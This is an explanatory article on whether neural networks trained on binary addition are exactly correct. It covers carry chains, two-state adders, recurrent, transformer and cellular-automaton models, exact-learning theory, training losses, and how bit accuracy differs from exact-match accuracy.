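# Binary addition learned by neural networks: whether a trained model is exactly right, and how to tell

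## Binary addition and what it means to have learned it

Binary addition is the addition of two numbers written in base 2, which uses only the digits 0 and 1. Computers do it without error using a small circuit. Researchers also train neural networks to do it from examples, mainly because it makes a good test. Anyone can work out the right answer, and the whole rule fits in a table of eight lines, yet one digit of the answer can depend on every digit of the two numbers. These networks often get nearly all random sums right but still fail on particular ones, mostly those in which a carry passes through many digits. The claim that a network "learned addition" therefore needs some care, and people who make it do not always mean the same thing.

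### Adding column by column

Binary addition uses the method children learn for decimal numbers. One number goes above the other, with digits of equal place value lined up in columns, and the columns are added from right to left. In base 2 the columns stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on from the right, so 0111 means 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Two 1s in a column make 2, which is 10 in base 2, so 0 goes under the column and 1 is carried into the next.

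Call the two bits (binary digits) of a column a and b, and the carry arriving from the right c. The bit to write under the column, the sum bit s, and the carry c′ that goes on to the next column are

- s = a XOR b XOR c
- c′ = 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, and 0 otherwise

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they agree, so s is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, writes the same two rules as arithmetic. The sum bit is the remainder when the total of the three bits is divided by 2, and the next carry is half the total, rounded down.

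Here is 0111 + 0001, that is 7 + 1, with column 0 as the lowest:

| Column | a | b | Carry in | Total | Sum bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer, read from column 3 down, is 1000, or 8. Changing only the lowest bit of the second number to 0 gives 0111 + 0000 = 0111, which differs from 1000 in all four bits.

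How a column affects a carry depends only on its own two bits. A column holding 1 and 1 creates a carry, whether or not one arrives. A column holding 0 and 0 stops any carry that reaches it, leaving a 1 in that column of the answer. A column whose bits differ is called a propagating column because it passes on whatever carry it receives. In the example, column 0 creates a carry, columns 1 and 2 pass it on, and column 3 stops it. A carry chain is a run of neighbouring columns through which a single carry travels. With random bits, half of all columns propagate, a quarter create a carry and a quarter stop one, so most chains are short.

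The sum of two four-bit numbers can need five bits, and four-bit hardware drops the fifth. Dive into Systems' *Addition*, a textbook chapter for beginners, works through 1100 + 0111, or 12 + 7, where the remaining four bits are 0011, or 3. In some experiments, the network must output the last carry as an extra bit, while in others it only has to add n-bit numbers modulo 2ⁿ, which leaves that bit out. The two tasks are not equally hard, because the extra bit depends on the most columns.

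### The two-state adder

Someone adding from the lowest column upwards has to remember very little. Once the sum bit is on paper, the columns already done matter only through the carry, which is 0 or 1. The procedure is therefore a finite-state transducer: a machine with finitely many states that reads symbols one by one and writes an output at each step. Each symbol is a column, the state is the carry, and the machine starts in state 0. Stoytchev, in *Serial Adder*, a set of lecture slides on digital logic, gives all eight of its transitions:

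| State (carry in) | Column (a, b) | Bit written | Next state (carry out) | The column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | stops |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | propagates |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | propagates |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | creates |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | stops |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | propagates |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | propagates |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | creates |

This two-state adder works on numbers of any length, unlike a circuit with a fixed number of input wires. A final column of two 0s makes it write out the last carry. In Anselmi's example, 9 + 5, the columns from lowest to highest are 11, 00, 01, 10 and the padding 00. The machine writes 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, which read backwards is 01110, binary for 14.

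The machine needs at least two states. With only one, its output could depend only on the current column, but a column of two 0s must give 0 or 1 depending on the carry. A machine that writes one answer bit per column as it reads must also start from the lowest bit. If they are read from the highest bit, 0111 + 0000 and 0111 + 0001 have the same first three columns, but their sums, 0111 and 1000, differ in the first bit.

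There is also a four-state version, which appears inside networks. If the machine's output must depend on its state alone, rather than on the state and the current column together, the state must hold both the carry and the latest sum bit. Stoytchev draws this machine too, with one state for each combination of the two bits.

### The networks

A neural network consists of simple units. Each multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the error on examples. The oldest kind of unit, the perceptron, outputs 1 if its total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces networks through perceptrons that act as logic gates, and its example of a program is the addition of very small binary numbers. Adding one column takes only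 two perceptrons. The first outputs c′ = 1 when a + b + c is at least 2. The second outputs s = 1 when a + b + c − 2c′ is at least 1. A network can therefore easily represent addition, and the open question in each case is which weights training finds.

Four kinds of network recur in this field.

A feedforward network takes all its inputs at once and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. Its width limits it to numbers of one size, so each bit length B needs its own network. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) proves that for every B there is a feedforward network of depth B, with 2B units per layer, that adds B-bit numbers modulo 2^B exactly.

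A recurrent network reads its input step by step and hands a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest form the new hidden state is

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the current input, here one column, W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and tanh squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. Nobody supplies the carry. The network has to encode it somewhere in hₜ. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a common variant in which learned gates control how much of the old state survives each step.

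A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes a whole sequence in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions using weights that the network computes for each input, a process called attention. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) point out in *Differentiable Exact Learning* that recurrent networks can imitate any finite-state transducer, while standard transformers have known limitations in tracking state. This point is about finite-state machines in general, so it does not rule out addition. Fast hardware adders compute the carries in a few parallel steps by working out whether whole groups of columns create or propagate a carry.

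A neural cellular automaton consists of a grid of cells and one learned local rule, which every cell applies repeatedly to its own values and those of its neighbours. *NCPU* (Zhechev and Walas, 2026) trains adders in which each cell holds 16 numbers and the rule covers a neighbourhood of 7 by 7 cells. The input bits sit on the left of the grid as discs of cells, and the answer has to appear on the right. A carry can reach a distant column only by passing through the cells in between.

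### Measures of success

Bit accuracy is the share of output bits that are right, and exact-match accuracy is the share of sums in which every output bit is right. Suppose a network adds eight-bit numbers, producing nine output bits, with a bit accuracy of 98%. If each wrong sum has one wrong bit, 18% of the sums are wrong. If each wrong sum has all nine bits wrong, only 2% are. Exact-match accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 82% to 98%. Carry mistakes tend to put several wrong bits in the same sum. For example, a network that loses the carry out of column 0 in 0111 + 0001 answers 0110 instead of 1000, which makes three bits wrong.

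Length generalization means giving right answers on numbers longer than any in training. Here too, reported accuracy depends on what counts as right. Zhechev and Walas trained automata on numbers of three or more bits and call their results up to eight bits near-perfect because bit accuracy was at least 98%. Papazov and colleagues note that much of the work on transformers that add decimal numbers counts a model as generalizing to a length if its exact-match accuracy there stays above 95%. Their own two measures allow no errors but use few sums. For uniform length generalization, a model must correctly add ten random pairs of numbers of a given length. For robust length generalization, it must also correctly add all pairs of numbers that repeat one digit throughout. They introduced the second measure because the Neural GPU, a neural cellular automaton from 2015, had added very long random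 binary numbers correctly but failed on such regular ones.

### Four claims in one phrase

When people say that a network learned addition, they may mean that it is right on average, that it is right on every pair of numbers of one fixed length, that it is right on numbers of every length, or that it works by the same procedure as column addition.

Average accuracy describes how a model performs on sums drawn at random. All ten eight-bit adders in Zhechev and Walas's main experiment reached 100% bit accuracy on random inputs. Zhechev and Walas then retrained two eight-bit models with the same code and tested them on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers. One model failed on seven pairs and the other on six. That is roughly one error in ten thousand sums, and a random test of ordinary size can miss errors that rare.

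If the width is fixed and small, one can test a model on every possible pair of inputs. Of thirteen four-bit automata that Zhechev and Walas checked, eleven were right on all 256 pairs. *PLOT* (2026), which studies methods for locating variables inside networks, includes a GRU with a hidden state of 16 numbers that is also right on all 256. Such a test leaves no sampling error, but its result holds only for that width and under the conditions of the test. The automata gave their answers within the 64 to 128 steps used in training. Four models were then run on to 1,024 steps, and three of them had lost most of their right answers by step 256.

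A network is correct at every length if it gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, however long. This is the strictest standard for a network's answers, and testing cannot establish it by itself because only finitely many pairs can be tested. Anselmi defines a zero-error adder this way, as a recurrent network whose outputs match the addition rule for sequences of arbitrary length, and gives proofs for some very small networks. The standard does not apply to a feedforward network with sixteen input bits, because its input size is fixed.

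A network can be correct at every length without doing column addition, because another rule gives the same answers without keeping a carry. For each column, this rule searches to the right, skipping every propagating column, until it reaches one whose two bits are equal. If those bits are both 1, it takes the incoming carry c to be 1. If they are both 0, or if no columns are left, it takes c to be 0. It then writes a XOR b XOR c as usual. For column 3 of 0111 + 0001, the rule skips columns 2 and 1, finds 1 and 1 in column 0, and correctly writes a 1. It is right for all numbers of all lengths, because a carry can start only in a column with two 1s and only propagating columns pass it on unchanged. The rule can process the columns in any order, or all at once, because it uses no result from another column. Since its answers always match those of the two-state adder, testing answers cannot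 show which of the two procedures a network follows. That requires examining the network's internals.

The idea of "the same procedure" is still somewhat loose. The four-state adder stores its latest sum bit and the two-state adder does not, but most people would say that both do column addition, since merging the four-state adder's states that share a carry produces the two-state adder. Unlike the other three claims, the claim about procedure therefore needs a stated way of matching the network's internal states with carries.

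### Exactness as a standard

The requirement that a learner be right everywhere predates the current wave of neural networks. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied learners that identify an unknown set by asking questions. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular item belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete set and receives either a yes or a counterexample, which is an item that belongs to the proposed set or the true set but not both. A learner exactly identifies the set if it always stops and names precisely that set, with only one guess, "and that guess must be exactly right".

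Addition fits this scheme if the items are triples of numbers and the set contains every triple whose third number is the sum of the first two. A training example then serves as an answered membership query. An equivalence query corresponds to comparing the trained network with addition on every input. Examples cannot replace that comparison because, according to University of Warsaw lecture notes, infinitely many regular languages (the sets of strings that finite-state machines can recognise) agree with any finite collection of membership answers.

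Angluin compared exact identification with Leslie Valiant's weaker criterion, probably approximately correct learning. Under Valiant's criterion, the learner sees items drawn at random from some distribution, and with high probability its guess must disagree with the truth on only a small share of that distribution. She showed that a learner can replace each equivalence query with enough random samples, but the result is then only approximately right. Going from approximate to exact learning can be much harder. If the unknown set contains a single string of n bits, approximate learning takes a number of samples proportional to n, while exact identification can take 2ⁿ − 1 equivalence queries.

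Her criterion requires the learner to name the right set, but the learner's description of that set can work in any way. For numbers of unlimited length, this amounts to being correct at every length, whatever the procedure. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) adopted this version as the goal for networks that do arithmetic in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*.

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) make the broadest recent case for the standard. Ordinary training minimises the average error under some distribution of inputs. They argue that for tasks with definite rules, the right quantity to minimise is the worst error over all inputs. A model that does well under every distribution is exact, because a distribution may put all its weight on one input. The language-model failures they cite are now dated, and they say that newer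 models often fix such problems, but their mathematical argument does not depend on those failures.

The paper uses two rules for comparing a pair of m-bit numbers. One outputs 1 if the left number is greater than the right, and the other outputs 1 if it is greater or equal. The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵐ for random pairs. A learner that never sees an equal pair can't tell which rule produced its examples. By the paper's theorem, every learner given fewer than 2ᵐ⁻¹ random examples has, for at least one of the two rules, at least a 1/4 chance of failing to identify it. For 32-bit numbers, this threshold is about two billion examples.

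This comparison is closely related to addition. If you flip every bit of the right-hand number and add the result to the left-hand number, the carry out of the top column is 1 exactly when the left-hand number is greater. If you also feed a carry of 1 into the lowest column, the carry out is 1 exactly when the left-hand number is greater or equal. The two rules give different answers only in the rare case where the numbers are equal. The bits being added then differ in every column, so every column propagates its incoming carry, and the carry into the lowest column travels the full width to the top.

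The bound does not apply directly to networks that learn to add. A comparison gives one bit per example, whereas a sum gives one bit per column, and those bits reveal the carries. A learner that applies one rule to all columns can also learn the rule from short chains and reuse it on long ones. György and colleagues allow for this possibility, showing that well-chosen examples can be vastly more efficient than random ones. For one standard type of linear classifier on d input bits, 2d + 2 well-chosen examples are enough to identify any target.

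György and colleagues also respond to objections. One is that present methods keep improving and may eventually remove all the mistakes that matter. They reply that even a very unlikely error is unacceptable where its consequences could be catastrophic, and that it helps to state the real goal. A harder objection is that nobody can check exactness. Checking a network that compares two m-bit numbers might require running it on all 2²ᵐ inputs, which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ at 32 bits. They accept the difficulty, recommend formal verification and deliberate searches for failures, and hold that exactness is worth aiming for even where a full check is infeasible.

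## Choosing the input format, network and training objective

The format of the two input numbers, the type of network, the output it must reproduce and the loss that training minimises all affect the chance of getting an exact adder. The input format can also change what kind of machine the task requires.

### Input format

The most direct format for a recurrent network copies the two-state adder by giving the network both bits of a column together, starting from the lowest column. The GRU in *PLOT* takes in one such pair at each step and updates its hidden state, and a weighted sum of the state's 16 numbers gives the sum bit. After the last column, a second set of weights gives the final carry from the same state. Each sum bit is computed from the hidden state alone, so the state has to hold the latest sum bit as well as the carry, as in the four-state adder, but it needs no other information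 however long the numbers are.

The other common format writes one number after the other, as in 101+1=. The network then has to store the whole first number before it can add anything. Two different first numbers give different sums when followed by the same second number, so the network must be in a different state after reading each one. There are 2ⁿ n-bit numbers, so it needs at least 2ⁿ distinguishable states, and no finite-state machine has enough for every n. The memory required therefore grows with the length of the numbers, whereas a fixed amount is enough for paired columns.

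The order of the answer's digits matters too. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), the target for 1011 + 0110 is 10001, with the highest bit first. A network that writes this answer from left to right has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit. If the answer starts with the lowest bit, the network can work out each carry as it writes the digits.

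A third format removes the carry by entering each number as a single value, x or y, instead of as separate bits. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* notes that ordinary addition without overflow then needs a network of only width 2 and depth 1. Two ReLU units, each of which outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise, are enough because max(0, x + y) − max(0, −x − y) = x + y. Such a network adds correctly, but it has no columns, so it is not evidence of whether a network can learn to carry.

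On a two-dimensional grid, the format also determines how far signals must travel. Zhechev and Walas compared two layouts for their cellular automata, one with the two numbers side by side in separate vertical strips and one with both numbers in a single strip. With four-bit numbers, all ten runs of each layout reached 100% bit accuracy on random sums, but the two-strip layout took 3,770 training steps on average and the single strip 9,976. With eight-bit numbers, the two-strip layout took 5,142 steps, while none of ten single-strip runs succeeded within 20,000. One that continued to 50,000 steps still had fewer than seven of its nine output bits right on average. The single strip also needed a larger grid (80 by 192 cells instead of 80 by 112), so the experiment does not separate the effect of arrangement from that of grid size.

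Signals that travel through a grid also need working cells along the way. Many cellular automata use a mask that switches off cells with values near zero. Zhechev and Walas found that single logic gates almost never trained successfully with the mask on, because it switched off the cells between input and output. They removed the mask for all their adders.

Another choice is which widths to include in training. Zhechev and Walas kept the lowest bit in the same place at every width, so a wider number fills more of the grid. Automata trained on two-bit numbers did worse as the test numbers got wider, unlike those trained on three bits or more. Zhechev and Walas suggest, but did not test, that a width of three matters because it is the smallest with a middle column. A model trained on two-bit numbers never has to pass a carry through a column with neighbours on both sides.

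### Memory for numbers that arrive one after the other

Many of the early experiments used consecutive numbers, so their results depend on memory as much as on carrying.

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, added stacks to a recurrent network. A stack is a memory that the network can access only at the top, by pushing a new item on or popping the top one off. Their adder had 100 hidden units and ten stacks, read sums such as 101+1= and wrote the answer with the lowest bit first. The combined length of the two numbers was less than 20 bits in training and up to 60 in testing. The networks generalized to longer numbers, but some runs overfitted, and results varied more between runs than on the paper's other tasks.

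In one successful network, Joulin and Mikolov could tell what several of the stacks did. One kept track of whether the network was reading the first number, reading the second or writing the answer. Two held the numbers themselves, one recorded the second number's length, and one switched between two values depending on whether there was a carry. Both numbers arrived with the highest bit first, so their lowest bits ended up on top of the stacks, where the network needed them for the first digit of its answer. With only one stack, the second number would have been on top of the first.

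Castellini (2019), in *Learning Numeracy*, trained Neural Turing Machines, which are networks that read and write a table of memory by spreading their attention over its rows. The numbers came one after the other, lowest bit first. Castellini compared three networks:

- a Neural Turing Machine with a feedforward controller and 15,011 parameters (adjustable weights)
- a Neural Turing Machine with a recurrent controller and 63,011 parameters
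- a plain LSTM with 333,059 parameters

A long short-term memory (LSTM) network is a gated recurrent network with a separate memory cell. Each network trained on a million sums of up to eight bits and made almost no errors on them by the end of training. On numbers of up to 48 bits, errors increased with length. The smallest network made the fewest errors, and the one with the recurrent controller did slightly worse than the plain LSTM.

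The smallest network, which had a feedforward controller, also had the clearest procedure. A feedforward controller has no state of its own, so it has to store any information it needs to keep in the table. This one wrote the first number into consecutive rows. As each bit of the second number arrived, it read the matching row and wrote a result further down the table. This is a sensible way to add, but the network still made mistakes on longer numbers.

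*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) is the largest of these comparisons. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, which they ranked by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. When the two numbers are written one after the other, addition falls into the group that needs a tape the machine can read and write anywhere. Training inputs had up to 40 symbols, and test inputs had 41 to 500.

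| Network | Score on binary addition |
|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 50.3% |
| Recurrent network with one stack | 52.7% |
| Transformer | 54.3% |
| LSTM | 55.5% |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 100.0% |

The score is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the longer inputs, for the best of ten training runs with different random seeds. Guessing gives 50%, so four of the five networks learned almost nothing that carried over to longer numbers. The one-stack network's failure is consistent with the first number being buried in its stack.

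Recurrent networks may still be able to learn to carry. In the same study, the plain recurrent network scored 100% on four tasks that need only a finite memory, including deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. Addition with paired columns also needs only a finite memory, though Delétang and colleagues did not test it. They warn that a failure shows only that their training found no solution. They add that a success does not establish that a network works at every length, since they tested only up to a maximum length and did not extract the machine inside the network.

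Later networks have done much better than most of these. According to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), improved transformers and recurrent networks now score up to 64.5% on this addition task, still far below the tape network. A cellular automaton has generalized to the longest numbers. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained it on 16-digit binary numbers, and it scored 100% in tests on numbers of up to a million digits. It repeats its local rule until nothing changes, so longer numbers take more steps.

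### Networks of fixed width

A feedforward network trained on n-bit sums has no inputs for an extra column. Building it with spare columns and filling them with 0s during training does not help, because each example changes a weight in proportion to its input. The weights on the spare columns are therefore still essentially random when one of those columns first contains a 1. Recurrent networks and cellular automata avoid this problem by using the same weights for every column.

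For any one width, exact weights do exist. Cannas (1995), in *Arithmetic Perceptrons*, constructed networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between inputs and outputs) that add two N-bit numbers, for any N. A simple construction of this kind uses three threshold units for each sum bit. To find sum bit k, add up the values of all columns from 0 to k:

T = (a₀ + b₀) + 2(a₁ + b₁) + 4(a₂ + b₂) + … + 2ᵏ(aₖ + bₖ)

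The three hidden units test whether T is at least 2ᵏ, at least 2 · 2ᵏ and at least 3 · 2ᵏ. The sum bit is the first result minus the second plus the third. In 0111 + 0001, for example, T for column 3 is 8, which is at least 8 but less than 16 and 24, so the sum bit is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1.

The weights in this construction double from each column to the next, so for 32-bit numbers they run from 1 to about two billion. Single-precision arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant bits, cannot hold T exactly beyond about 23 columns. Deeper networks can avoid such large weights. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* replaces each gate of a circuit with a small group of units, so the size of the network grows with the number of gates. That method works for essentially any circuit, including ones that no training run would find, so we can learn little from it about what training will do.

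One of the first experiments with backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change, showed a gap between what a network can represent and what training finds. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described the experiment in their 1986 chapter *Learning Internal Representations*. Their network added two-bit numbers using four input units, two hidden units and three output units. Inputs could also connect directly to outputs, and the first hidden unit could feed the second.

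One exact solution for adding two 2-bit numbers, drawn by hand, uses the two carries as hidden units. The first turns on when both low bits are 1. The second turns on when at least two of three signals are on: the two high bits and the first carry. The middle output adds the same three signals and subtracts 2 if the second carry is on. This scheme extends to m-bit numbers with m hidden units.

Training sometimes found nearly the same network, but about half the time it got stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though better weights exist elsewhere. The network learns the lowest sum bit before the middle one, and it needs a hidden unit to do so. If that is the second hidden unit, the first cannot receive the carry, because the link between them runs only from the first to the second. The stuck network got 15 of 16 sums and 47 of 48 output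 bits (98%) right. Its only error was on 3 + 3, for which it gave 100 instead of 110.

Adding one hidden unit solved the problem in every run that Rumelhart and colleagues tried, and they expected larger numbers to need two or three more. The network can represent addition without the extra unit, but with it, a bad early choice no longer rules out a solution.

A modern re-run, cybertronai's *Binary addition (two 2-bit numbers)*, succeeded much less often, in 3 of 50 runs with three hidden units and none of 50 with two. These rates are not comparable with those from 1986 because the re-run left out both the direct links from inputs to outputs and the link between hidden units. It also does not establish whether its two-unit network could represent all 16 sums.

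### Answers or traces

Most of these networks learned from answers only. Training compared their output with the true sum and did not specify the intermediate steps. Trace supervision also trains the network on those steps. A trace of 0111 + 0001 might list the carries out of columns 0 to 3, which are 1, 1, 1 and 0.

In binary addition, the inputs and the answer already determine these carries, because s = a XOR b XOR c in every column and so c = a XOR b XOR s. Traces help by making the search easier. With answers only, the network has to learn to represent the carry and to update it at the same time, and a wrong high bit may come from a mistake in any lower column. With traces, each column becomes a separate small problem with only eight cases to learn.

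Papazov and colleagues compared training on answers only with training on traces for binary addition. The Neural GPU, trained on answers only, used about 200,000 examples with numbers of up to 20 digits. On their stricter test, which includes numbers that repeat one digit, it passed only up to 20 digits, and how far it generalized depended heavily on the random seed. Their own networks learned from traces of additions with numbers of at most three digits. In a later paper by Papazov and colleagues, several such networks passed the test at 5,000 digits. The networks also differ in design, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the traces.

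Training on traces does not guarantee success either, because a network can get every step of the training traces right and still fail when it has to work from its own earlier results. A recent study of multiplication gives the clearest example and also measures the effects of network size and random seed.

### Size and random seed in a multiplication study

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) trained a cellular automaton to multiply binary numbers rather than add them, but multiplication includes the same kind of carrying as addition.

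The input is a grid in which the cell in row i and strip j holds the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. At each step, values slide diagonally towards the first strip. There, each cell divides its value by 2, keeps the remainder and passes the quotient to the next cell. Every update depends only on a 3-by-3 neighbourhood of cells. The network learned this one-step rule from random intermediate grids for numbers of two to six bits.

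The format leaves the network much less to learn. The grid starts with all the bit products filled in, and each cell also receives a signal that is +1 if its value is even and −1 if it is odd, so the network does not have to learn to tell even from odd. After each step, the program rounds every cell to a whole number, which stops small errors from building up.

Wei trained networks of four sizes with ten random seeds each:

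| Parameters | Seeds that succeeded, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 81 | 3 |
| 161 | 9 |
| 321 | 10 |
| 641 | 10 |

The three successes at 81 parameters show that a network of that size can represent the rule, but the other seven runs failed to learn it. In five of those, the network put carries in the wrong place, and in two it lost accuracy gradually. As in 1986, training was more reliable with a larger network than necessary. Ten successes in ten runs is still a small sample, and at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in four.

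The automaton, which has 321 parameters, multiplied every test pair correctly at lengths up to 4,096 bits, although Wei tested only 50 random pairs at each length above 16 bits. Wei also trained three transformers and Mamba, a recent recurrent design, on the same grids. All four predicted single steps with 100% accuracy but fell to 0% on longer numbers when they had to apply their own rule repeatedly. Single-step accuracy is therefore not enough to judge a trace-trained network, which also has to be tested on whole calculations.

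### The training objective

Training usually minimises a loss of the form

L = cross-entropy + λ · R

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right symbol. R is an optional penalty on the weights, and λ sets its strength. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. This formula does not count wrong answers, and it covers only the cases in the training data. For example, the automata that Zhechev and Walas trained never updated their grids more than 128 times for any one sum during training, so nothing in the loss favoured automata that kept their answer beyond that point, and most of those tested did not.

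A direct way to study a training objective is to start with a network known to be exact and check whether a different network scores better on that objective. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) did this in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, using strings made of n a's followed by n b's. The network reads such a string and predicts each next symbol, so it has to count the a's to predict when the b's will end. They hand-built an LSTM that does this correctly for every n.

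They then trained networks of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The longest training string had 21 a's. The network that did best on held-out strings first failed at n = 73 and scored 77.3% on a test that ran to n = 1,500, where the hand-built network scored 100%. The two had almost identical cross-entropy on the training data, about 0.358, even though one was exact and the other miscounted.

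Lan and colleagues computed the loss at many points around the hand-built network. With an L1 or L2 penalty, the lowest loss was at a different point. Accuracy at that point was 99.87% with L2. With L1, it was 100% at λ = 0.1, 96.2% at λ = 0.5 and 0% at λ = 1. They explored only a small part of the space of possible weights, and they acknowledge that an exact network with a low penalty might exist elsewhere.

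In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with exact networks and trained them further on three tasks. They used gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes the weights in many small steps. The table shows how far the loss on test strings was above the best possible value before and after this training.

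| Task | Exact network | After training, no penalty | After training, L1 | After training, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, then n b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| n a's, n b's, then n c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Matched brackets | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Training increased the exact network's loss in all nine cases, mostly by small amounts. These increases do not show how many strings the networks would now get wrong.

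Both groups propose a different objective, minimum description length. It minimises the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to describe the data with the network's help. Each weight is encoded as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) takes fewer bits than the smaller number 0.02234 (1117/50,000). Storing accidental details of the data in very precise weights then no longer improves the objective. Gradient descent cannot minimise this objective, because the length of a fraction jumps as the weight changes. Abudy and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes and keeps the better networks. Across six tasks, the resulting networks had a test loss within about 2% of the best possible, compared with up to 39% above it for the same search without any penalty.

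Neither study tested addition. Lan and colleagues used a single task. Abudy and colleagues used six, including one called "Arithmetic Syntax", in which the network predicts the next symbol in strings such as ((1+1)+(1+1)) but never works out a sum.

One cause of the drift in these tasks does not apply to addition. The next symbol in them is partly random, so a network can achieve a lower training loss than the exact one by fitting accidental frequencies in a finite sample. A sum has only one right answer, so no network can make fewer mistakes than an exact adder on any sample. But many inexact networks can do equally well on the training sums, and the loss then does not favor the exact one.

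A penalty on the weights can even favour an inexact adder. Suppose that a single unit stores the carry, that the bits enter as −1 and +1, and that the unit follows the rule

hₜ = tanh(w hₜ₋₁ + u(aₜ + bₜ))

With a large enough u, a column of two 1s makes h positive, which stands for a carry, and a column of two 0s makes it negative. In a propagating column, the two bits cancel and leave hₜ = tanh(w hₜ₋₁). If w is greater than 1, h settles at a fixed positive or negative value, and the carry survives any number of propagating columns. If w is 1 or less, h shrinks at each propagating column. With w = 0.9, at most 59% of h is left after five of them and 0.5% after fifty. Long runs of propagating columns are rare in random sums, so a network with w = 0.9 could get all of its training sums right, and its L1 or L2 penalty would be lower than that of an otherwise identical network with a larger w.

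Neither study shows whether gradient descent would break an exact adder in this way. Minimizing description length has at least produced a small recurrent adder, again by evolutionary search.

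## What accuracy on random inputs shows and misses

Researchers usually test a trained adder by running it on random pairs of numbers and counting the right answers. To interpret the score, you need to know what counts as a right answer, how many sums the test contained and how often random sums need a long carry.

### From bits to whole sums

Suppose a network gets each output bit right with probability p, and errors in different bits are independent. The chance that all m bits of an answer are right is then pᵐ. For p = 0.999 and m = 100, this is about 0.905, so almost one answer in ten contains an error.

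Without the assumption of independence, bit accuracy only sets limits on exact-match accuracy, as with the nine-bit answers in the first section. For answers of 100 bits:

| Bit accuracy | Lowest exact match | Exact match if errors are independent | Highest exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 99.0% | 99.99% |

The third column also explains some sudden jumps in accuracy during training. As bit accuracy rises gradually from 99% to 99.9%, exact-match accuracy can jump from 37% to 90% without any abrupt change in the network.

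One carry mistake can make several bits wrong, so bit errors are not independent. If a network loses a carry into a column but otherwise follows the addition rule, that column's sum bit is wrong. If the column's two input bits differ, the next column misses its carry too, and the errors continue up to and including the first column whose two bits are equal. In a random sum, the two bits of each column differ with probability 1/2, so one lost carry causes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 wrong bits on average. A bit accuracy of 99.9% on 100 bits means 0.1 wrong bits per answer, or 0.05 lost carries, so about 95% of answers are fully right, compared with 90.5% if bit errors were independent.

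The errors also depend on the sum. A network that loses a carry only after it has travelled 20 columns gets nearly all sums right and a few wrong every time, so no single p describes both groups.

Bit accuracy and exact-match accuracy can differ widely, as Freivalds and Liepins (2017) show for multiplication in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*. They trained five networks to multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits and tested them on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. At 2,000 bits, all five had a bit accuracy above 90%, and two were above 99%, but many of the long products contained an error. Most of the networks also made a few errors on short products, sometimes even on ones from the training set. The best network got 19 of 1,024 products wrong at 2,000 bits, an exact-match accuracy of 98%. A product of two 2,000-bit numbers has about 4,000 bits, so if errors were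 independent, a bit accuracy of 99% would leave almost no product entirely correct. A bit accuracy reported only as above 99% is therefore compatible with almost any exact-match accuracy.

An average over bits can also hide a single bit that the network never learned. In a preliminary experiment, Zhechev and Walas trained one cellular automaton to carry out eight operations on eight-bit numbers, including addition. It got at least 98.6% of the result bits right for every operation. But it had to output the final carry of an addition separately, and it got that bit right at most 45% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, and with 64 test inputs per operation, the difference could be chance. If a model gets all eight result bits right but guesses the final carry, its bit accuracy is 94%, but only half of its answers are right.

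### A test without errors

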